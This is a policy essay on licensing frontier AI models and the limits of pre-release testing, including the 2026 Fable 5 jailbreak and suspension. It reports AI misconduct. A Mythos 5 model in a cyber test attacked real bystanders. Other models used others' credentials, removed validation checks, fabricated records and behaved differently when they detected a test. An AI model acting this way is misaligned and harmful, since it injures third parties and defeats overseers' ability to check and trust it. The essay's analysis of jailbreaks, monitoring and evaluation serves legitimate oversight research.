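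The models kept inside the company are also stronger than the ones it releases. On Anthropic's capability index, Fable 5.2, the best model it had released by early December, scores 179.4. An unreleased model from September scored 181.8, and another from November scored 186.3. An examiner who sees only what the company wants to sell is therefore examining a weaker model than its own staff already use.

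A wider rule could reach these models. Amodei's November principles would cover training and internal use as well as release. California moved partway in that direction the same month. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations, released by Newsom, for independent testing through training, development and deployment, and for a state power to order an emergency shutdown. SB 53 already makes the largest developers send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These measures would not need a new theory of regulation because, as METR points out, governments already require strict security for research on dangerous pathogens and for nuclear technology long before deployment.

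*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* shows why some advocates stop short of requiring approval for models used only inside a laboratory. It proposes licences for very large training runs, but it also defends a power to pause releases on the ground that regulators would not interfere while developers train, test and refine their models. This protects research, but a dangerous model that is never released could still go unexamined. Laboratories change their models constantly, so requiring an official to approve each internal version would halt the work. A sensible rule would more likely set conditions in advance, such as security for the weights, monitoring of agents and a test for dangerous capabilities before staff start to use a model widely.

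Even conditions of this kind take time and staff. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to security, safety and compliance, is moving more than 100 further employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The fixes are reassuring, but the number of vulnerabilities is rather alarming. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches objects that the company alone decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

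Outside inspectors could settle such disputes, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to let several organisations place evaluators inside the company. A recent trial run, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on unusually good access to the company. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. A government inspector would face the same limits on publishing evidence, so the public would have to take the inspector's word. The inspector's files would also become another target for theft.

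### Foreign and open-weight models

A national authority can refuse a licence only to a developer who needs one. If a company in another country offers a model over the internet, the authority might be able to block the service in its own market. If that company publishes the weights, as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did in January 2025, the authority has no service to block and cannot recall the copies.

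The authority can, however, refuse a licence to a domestic developer of open-weight models before the weights are released. This is one of the most useful things a licence can do, because a refusal after release would have no effect. It also attracts the strongest political opposition. Defenders of open models have attacked the FRONTIER Act because a regulator might one day move its thresholds. Mowshowitz replies in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can deal with catastrophic risk while letting anyone publish any open model, whatever the government thinks of it. That argument is hard to answer. But a strict domestic rule would burden American open-weight developers and not their Chinese competitors, and users could switch to the Chinese models.

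Attackers already use open models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. So a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be useful to criminals. The Centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is evidence that some models useful to criminals would escape any licensing scheme, though so far the result has been ordinary crime on a larger scale rather than catastrophe.

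Whether it stays that way depends on how far these models trail the frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. Epoch's older figures show a similar gap for open-weight models. In December 2025 the best of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 145.3, while the leading model overall, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0. Epoch finds that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 8.7-point gap equals about seven and a half months of progress. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, despite constant talk of China catching up.

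Suppose an American authority refuses a licence in January to a model that is very good at breaking into computers. On these estimates, a Chinese model of similar ability appears around August, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can download it. The refusal has then delayed wide access by seven months. That delay could help a lot with software flaws, because defenders can use the time to fix them, which is why Anthropic gave infrastructure providers access to Mythos before releasing it more widely. It would help less against biological weapons, because nobody can make people resistant to them in seven months.

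A licence might lengthen China's seven-month lag. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that have already worked and picking up leaked ideas. It estimates that without this help they would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of safety testing, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the real gap might hold or even widen. This weakens the common objection that a licence would hand the lead to China. But the estimate is rough, and a release delay wouldn't stop the theft of secrets, leaks by researchers or chip smuggling.

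A rule would have to be international to catch foreign models properly. Several proposals for such an agreement rely on monitoring large stocks of AI chips. Anthropic's disclosure weakens these proposals, because a country or company could build a capable model with fewer chips than the planners had assumed. Nesov is less pessimistic in his forum comment. He argues that the important question is how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need, and he guesses that a model on the level of Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations even with this year's more efficient methods. An agreement would also need China's consent, and the usual source of leverage, American control over advanced chips, works only while China can't make or smuggle enough of them.

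Without an agreement, a government could still ban domestic companies from hosting or using unlicensed foreign models. Honest users such as banks and hospitals would obey and lose some cheap, useful software, but the people the National Cyber Security Centre is worried about would ignore the ban.

### Developers who ignore the rule

A developer who should apply for a licence may also decide not to. A company could leave some training runs out of the total and declare a model just under the licensing threshold. It could also describe a wide release as a trial with partners, or release the model openly and pay the fine.

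SB 53 gives an idea of how small that fine might be. A large developer that fails to publish the required documents or report an incident, or that lies about its compliance, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Infobae cites and OpenAI has not confirmed. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million roughly every ten and a half minutes. A licensing law would presumably set much heavier penalties, but if it copied SB 53's, companies that complied would give up weeks of sales to avoid a fine equal to minutes of revenue.

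Outsiders would also struggle to spot a false declaration. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish says that even Anthropic's limited disclosure hurts it competitively. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, had estimated that one generation of Claude Opus took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, but after the disclosure he thought the true figure was probably below 10^26. If a well-informed observer can be wrong by a factor of three or more, an authority relying on public information could not tell an honest company just under the threshold from a dishonest one well above it.

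A wider rule does nothing about this by itself and may make it worse, because a lower threshold gives more developers a reason to hide. Information from inside the companies would help. SB 53 already forbids companies to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and METR has asked for much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Such protection costs little, but it works only if somebody is willing to talk. Finding a training run that nobody reports is harder, and it gets harder as models need less computing, because there is less for an inspector to find.

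## How much can an examination before release show?

Once a law-abiding developer submits its model, examiners have perhaps a month to decide whether it is too dangerous to release. Even if they are skilled and the company has falsified nothing, they can show much less than the word "approved" suggests. They can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous by watching it do so, but they can't prove in the same way that it is unable to, because one more attempt or a cleverer prompt might have succeeded. So although a single demonstration can justify a refusal, an approval has to rest partly on an argument about things that nobody tried.

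### What examiners do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, already does much of what a licensing authority's examiners would do. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, covering areas such as cyber security, chemistry and biology.

In a capability evaluation, examiners give a model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. A typical cyber task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process for a set of mostly software, machine learning and cyber tasks. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. They adjust this setup on practice tasks until the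 model stops failing for trivial reasons, then run it six times on each task in a larger set. Afterwards they check whether the model cheated or ran out of budget, and several people review the suspicious runs. About 1,000 runs should in theory take a day, but something usually breaks and the job takes at least one to two weeks.

In red-teaming, examiners test the model's safeguards by playing hostile users and trying to get past its refusals, filters and monitoring. They most want to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safety rules rather than a trick that works for one request.

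Examiners also test how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to cause harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists some of the faults the company tests for: getting round explicit restrictions, hiding obstacles from the user, taking destructive actions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents.

A test of a model's abilities can also reveal misconduct by accident. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with its cyber safeguards off and a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Its actions included an attempted supply-chain attack on people who had no part in the test. Such an attack usually means tampering with software that the victims trust.

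Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar faults.

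### Failures too rare to find

AISI would almost certainly have noticed a fault that occurs in a fifth of runs. But if Mythos 5 misbehaved in only one run in a thousand, AISI would have had about a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 43 runs.

There is a simple formula for how much a clean record proves. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper bound on p, look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

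(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. After 300 trials without a failure, an examiner can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below about 0.1%.

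Examiners need about three million trials without a failure to put an upper bound of one in a million on a model's failure rate. At METR's ideal pace of 1,000 runs a day, that would take more than eight years. METR's tasks are long, though, and examiners could get through short questions much faster. A single failure along the way would raise the number of trials needed for the same bound to about 4.7 million, provided there was no second failure.

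If people use a model 100 million times a day, a failure rate at the upper bound of one in a million means 100 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but three million clean trials can't establish that. To lower the bound to one expected failure a day, the examiners would need about 300 million clean trials. A hundred failures a day might be tolerable if each is a wrong date in a history essay, but clearly isn't if each gives usable instructions for making a pathogen.

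METR faces a milder version of the same problem. It reports the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, and explains that a 99% figure would require many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A regulator worried about catastrophe would want to know about failure rates far below 1%.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. That may be roughly true for ordinary customers, but it isn't for attackers, who adjust each prompt after seeing the response to the last one. When a prompt works, they reuse it and may post it for others to copy. Their attempts are therefore not independent, and neither are the resulting failures, because every copy of the model has the same weakness.

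Suppose only one possible prompt in a billion gets past a filter. Examiners who test three million prompts chosen at random have a 99.7% chance of finding none that do. An attacker who finds one could then succeed nearly every time by reusing it, until the developer notices and fixes the filter.

The effort it takes to break a safeguard is a better measure of its strength than a failure rate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. But every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Several hours of expert time is not much for a group planning a serious attack, and once somebody publishes the method, others need only copy it.

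OpenAI uses AI agents to search for bad conduct in a similar way. These agents change the task or its surroundings, watch how the model responds, and adapt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, and making up replacement records without telling the user.

A search like this can find rare failures much faster than random sampling, but it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use, because the auditors arranged the circumstances. Random sampling does measure that rate, though it may miss the worst behaviour altogether. A licensing authority would need to do both, and it couldn't combine the results into one number.

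### What a pass is worth

These difficulties don't make an examination worthless. Suppose that 5% of submitted models are dangerous. Suppose also that the examination catches 80% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the safe ones (its specificity). These are invented figures, as no real ones exist. Out of 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Refused | Passed | Total |
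|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Safe | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All models | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,125 models that pass, 100 are dangerous, or about one in 91. A pass therefore lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 1.1%, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to use the model, but it does not guarantee that the model is safe.

The remaining risk also adds up across approvals. If the authority approves 20 models and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about one in five. After 100 approvals, it is about two in three.

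How much a pass should reassure someone depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who thinks 30% of frontier models are dangerous should still put the probability that a model is dangerous at about 8% after it passes the same examination. So people who disagree about the dangers of AI may still disagree after a model passes, even if they accept the results and reason correctly.

If the authority had a second team examine each model, and that team was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, the probability would fall from 1.1% to about 0.2%. But two teams using the same tests will mostly miss the same models, so the real gain would be smaller. The authority would probably learn more from a second team that worked differently.

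The 80% figure deserves the most suspicion. A hospital can measure the accuracy of a cancer test by trying it on patients whose diagnosis later becomes clear, but nobody has a collection of catastrophically dangerous AI models to test an examination on. Researchers could plant dangerous behaviour in practice models and see whether examiners find it, but that would measure only how well examiners find the kinds of danger researchers think to plant.

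### How hard examiners push a model

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out the most a model can do. If they do too little, even just by stopping the model too soon, a dangerous model can look harmless.

AISI's 2026 study *More compute, more capability* measured how evaluation results change with test-time compute, the computing that a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, and most evaluations limit it. AISI's researchers raised the limit in steps. Models solved about 8% of AISI's own cyber tasks only when they could use ten million tokens or more, and some of these tasks took as many as 50 million. On two public collections of software tasks, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million improved performance by about 25%.

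The researchers then compared how long each task would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any AI agent had used to solve it. They used 78 cyber tasks from AISI, with results from 11 frontier models, and 211 software tasks from METR, with results from 20. In both sets, longer tasks needed more tokens. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a task a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's.

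A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a smaller budget, the examiners would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the model lacked the skill, when it had only run out of tokens.

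AISI summarises a model's cyber ability by the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. For the best models this was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose a law refused a licence to any model that could complete tasks that take an expert hacker eight hours. The same model would pass with the smaller budget and fail with the larger one. Unless the law also set the budget, whoever paid for the tests could determine the result by choosing how many tokens to allow.

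The gap is also growing, because newer models make better use of extra compute than older ones. Among models released over the past year, the trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper when they were tested with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An authority that kept the same token budget every year would understate both the models' ability and how quickly it was improving.

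More compute doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. If that is right, a small budget may be less misleading for biology questions that only a laboratory experiment could answer. But the researchers have tested the link between task length and compute only in cyber security and software.

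A hostile government could probably spend far more on attacking one target than an authority spends on a whole examination, and ordinary criminals will be able to afford more as tokens get cheaper. If a model's results are still improving when the test stops, its score is only a minimum, when the authority needs to know the most the model can do.

### Tests that are too easy

A bigger budget won't help examiners who have run out of hard tasks. METR was close to that position in March 2026, when it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR mainly measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

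The interval was so wide because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. A few lucky or unlucky results on those five could greatly change the estimate. In May METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR released an improved set of tests at the end of January, only weeks before it examined the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks taking at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. By March, a model was at the upper limit of what the new set could measure.

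Long tasks are slow and expensive to produce. METR times most of its tasks by first paying skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do them. An authority that wanted three people to attempt each of 40 new 40-hour tasks would need 4,800 hours of expert labour. That is more than two years' work for one full-time employee, and it doesn't include designing the tasks. Several people could share the work, but the authority would still have to start well before it knew what the next models could do.

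The limit moved in November, when Kinniment and colleagues published an update to METR's tests, with tasks far longer than the old ones and some that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one task, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. So for now, a licensing authority probably couldn't solve its shortage of hard tests by having AI write them.

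Tests can also make a model look more capable than it would be in practice. Most of METR's tasks are designed to be self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check for success. Real work, including criminal work, is messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks. An authority can't assume that this error cancels out the effect of small budgets and easy tests, because nobody knows the size of either error for a particular danger.

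An average score can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with an unremarkable overall score could therefore be completely reliable at the task an examiner should worry about most.

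Capacity is a further problem. METR chooses which models to test and doesn't promise to cover them all. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. A voluntary evaluator can reasonably leave such gaps, but a licensing authority would have to examine every model properly, keep developers waiting or lower its standards.

### Harms nobody thought to test for

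Examiners have to define failure before they can count failures. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. They also doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to the harms of frontier AI.

Carpenter and Ezell think red-teaming is biased towards scenarios that people have already imagined. They compare it to the stress tests that regulators used before 2008 to judge whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies at the centre of the American mortgage market, would survive a downturn. The regulators considered a fall in house prices but underestimated how severe it would be. Carpenter and Ezell connect this with what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than what has happened before.

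American bank supervisors see hundreds or thousands of figures about each bank every quarter, and by 2022 government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners. Carpenter and Ezell observe that frontier AI developers face nothing comparable, and that some of the relevant information, such as detailed records of internal tests, may not exist.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that 5% of models are dangerous, but that half of those are dangerous in a way no test covers. The examination catches 80% of the other half, and so 40% of dangerous models overall. A pass then lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 3.2%, while the authority believes the probability is 1.1%. The examiners couldn't discover the mistake from their records, because they would have no results for a danger they hadn't tested for.

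This argument can go too far, because an authority that refused every model that might have an unimagined flaw would refuse every model. Carpenter and Ezell reject the rule that regulators should choose the most restrictive response whenever somebody can imagine the end of the world. They say that anyone who considers such a scenario should also consider how people would probably respond to it. That is reasonable, but officials still have to make a judgement about the unknown, and they can't settle it with test results.

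Realistic tests can at least reveal unexpected faults. AISI discovered how Mythos 5 would treat real people because the model had internet access. AISI no longer provides that access as standard in its cyber tests. The change protects bystanders and is hard to object to after what happened, but it makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers will use the model.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, much as some diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. OpenAI warns that this can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it will be in use. Monitoring the model after release may not make up for this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

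### What testing does well, and how it could improve

Testing is most useful against faults that are fairly common and that the developer can fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI has done this in cooperation with the companies, so a licence isn't strictly necessary. But a licensing authority could require repairs before release, which a voluntary tester can only request.

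Tests are also better at comparing models than at predicting how often one will fail. OpenAI found that models that scored better in a conduct evaluation generally behaved better in real use too, even though the evaluation didn't match the actual frequency of bad behaviour. An authority might therefore be able to show that a new model behaves no worse than those already on the market. This is a weaker claim than a stated rate of harm, and it would be of little use if the existing models were too dangerous, but the evidence might support it.

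AISI wants evaluators to report how a model's results change as its compute budget grows, instead of a single score. It is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking that more compute no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. Since runs with very large budgets are expensive, it is also working on ways to forecast their results from smaller ones. If those forecasts prove reliable, an authority could examine many more models without making the tests easier.

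OpenAI makes its tests of behaviour more realistic by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having a new model continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, another model simulates their responses. Inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal to the model that it is being tested, so the company has to keep checking the results against behaviour in live use. It also plans to make its adversarial auditors a core source of evidence for its safety cases. Carpenter and Ezell suggest giving red-teamers greater access to models and combining tests of behaviour with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Interpretability might catch some faults that don't show in a model's answers, though in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell considered it an open question how much these methods could reveal about large models.

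Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated. This seems right, particularly because Mythos 5 reached that conclusion on poor grounds while it was attacking real people. If examiners accepted this excuse, a developer could use it to dismiss many of the failures they find.

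An authority could also be more open about the limits of its tests. In its approval notice for the imaginary Larkspur 3, it might report that experts had searched for a universal jailbreak for 200 hours without finding one. It might add that the model had stayed within its instructions in 3,000 realistic runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to one in 1,000, and that its hacking ability had stopped improving at 50 million tokens per task. A hospital or a bank could use those figures to decide what further precautions to take, and an outside expert could dispute them.

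## What can make an approved model dangerous later?

Even a frank approval notice describes a model as it was on the day it was examined. Drug regulators can accept that limit because drug law, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, regulates a fixed molecule even more than the firm. Regulators still learn more about the molecule from further trials and reports of side effects, and can then revise the label or withdraw the drug. With an AI model, the product changes too, and attackers can find new ways to misuse it even if its weights stay the same.

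### How the risk changes

A company can release one model as several products, so it isn't obvious which product an authority would be approving. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier detected a request about cyber security, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards, and only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. An approval of the weights alone would have covered both versions. The authority would have to approve the weights together with their safeguards, which a company can change more quickly than any other part of the product.

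Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards soon after launch. The original classifier stopped the model from answering almost all biology questions, because Anthropic's tests indicated that it could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. On 7 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company introduced a retrained classifier that handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Most of the newly permitted questions concern things like lab results and school biology, and Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The change probably did more good than harm. But if an authority had approved the model in June because it answered almost no biology questions, that reason would have been out of date within two months.

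At launch, Anthropic also kept data from all use of Fable 5 for 30 days as a safeguard, so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that when the company released the next version, Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers use either model without any data retention until a new system for storing the records on the customers' own cloud servers was ready.

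The new version was also much more capable, scoring 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5. A law that let an approval carry over to minor updates would need its own definition of "minor", because the company chooses the version number. Earlier tests don't carry over either. The UK's AISI had examined Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic did commission other outside organisations to test the new version.

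Tools can make a model more capable without any further training. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, Fable 5 scored 57.8% unaided and 63.8% with tools. A tool that lets a model act may matter far more than that six-point gain. Shortly before Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic previewed a standard that allows Claude to operate laboratory equipment directly. Extra computing at the time of use can also make a model more capable, as AISI found when it raised its token budgets. Customers may also be able to fine-tune a model, which alters its weights and can weaken refusals that the examiners tested, even if the customer only wanted a better legal assistant.

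Attackers' methods can also improve after a model is approved. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reports that by January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences had survived more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. It also reports that AISI developed a stronger method of attack in February, and in April found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These were different companies' systems, so the figures don't measure a decline in any one model's defences. But an authority that approved a model in January would have tested it against weaker attacks than the model faced by the spring.

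### The suspension of Fable 5

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that these tests showed the safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the launch announcement had disclosed that AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing period. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, says that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

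Anthropic also said at launch that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* reports that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and received no objection.

On the evening of 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary and other senior officials. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards, and Fable 5 had then identified software vulnerabilities for them. Amazon was in an odd position to report this because it was Anthropic's largest investor, its main cloud provider and a competitor. But at least five other companies also contacted the administration that Thursday and Friday.

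Accounts of the next day differ. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites officials who said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. It also cites a source familiar with Anthropic's position, who said the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat.

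On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

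Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a select group of American companies and federal agencies. Bove (2026) gives their number as more than 100 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back online worldwide on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to deal with the bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 69 attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic replies that the rare answers that slip through may lack the detail an attacker needs,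 and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. Still, the 99% applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and the next bypass will presumably be different.

### Did the examination miss a flaw?

The administration thought the flaw was serious. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or remove the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. By this account, outsiders found in two days a flaw that thousands of hours of testing had missed. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method. The evidence for that is unclear, and Anthropic disputed it.

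Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor. Its classifiers block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the company believed the technique had unblocked only requests within that margin. In its tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5.

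If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers very little. But Anthropic's claim that it involved only routine defensive work seems rather generous, because a list of cyber uses that Anthropic published after the model's return puts exploit development among the high-risk activities Fable 5 should refuse. So the examination probably missed a flaw that let through something the safeguards were meant to stop, but the flaw was probably not very dangerous.

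Much of the evidence for that second conclusion comes from Anthropic, the company that had most to lose. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement would be striking, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, but the report of it comes from Anthropic.

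There was also no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knows what made the model too dangerous to release or what would have made it safe enough. It calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Cato also dislikes FDA-style approval, but argues that a regime established by Congress would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the severity.

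Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with industry partners. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much it lets an attacker do beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability from 2021. If no other tool could find it at the time, the jailbreak would rate as serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the rating falls to zero, although the model does the same thing either way. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it means that a model's rating can improve simply because somebody else has released something equally risky.

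By the time Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic openly allowed the public version to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic now permitted much of what Amazon had reported in June as a breach of the safeguards.

No licence was in force, so the case can't show that licensing failed. The pre-launch tests were voluntary, and the government's lack of objection wasn't an approval. A licensing authority might have tested for longer, or refused the model because of AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak. It seems more likely that the authority would have approved Fable 5, whose safeguards had done better than any before them, and then received the same phone call two days later. The case is better evidence of what happens after release. Outsiders found a flaw almost at once, and the developer repaired it in under three weeks by changing the product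 the examiners had tested.

### When a change needs new approval

If the law had required a new 30-day examination of every change, Fable 5 would have stayed offline until the end of July, even though the new classifier was ready by 30 June. If nobody had suspended the model, users would have spent that month with a version known to be flawed while the fix awaited approval.

The examiners would soon fall behind. If a developer adjusted its safeguards once a week and examining each change took one team two weeks, a single model would keep two teams busy all year. Developers would probably respond by making fewer changes, including fewer repairs.

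Something like this has already happened in medicine. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain that under European rules, updating a medical AI system can require a new assessment, and that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on the oversight of medical AI, the United States had authorised more than 1,500 medical AI devices by June 2026, and these are also generally locked after authorisation.

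If changes to an approved model needed no further approval, the certificate would soon describe a model that no longer existed. A cynical company could pass the examination with very strict filters and relax them the following week.

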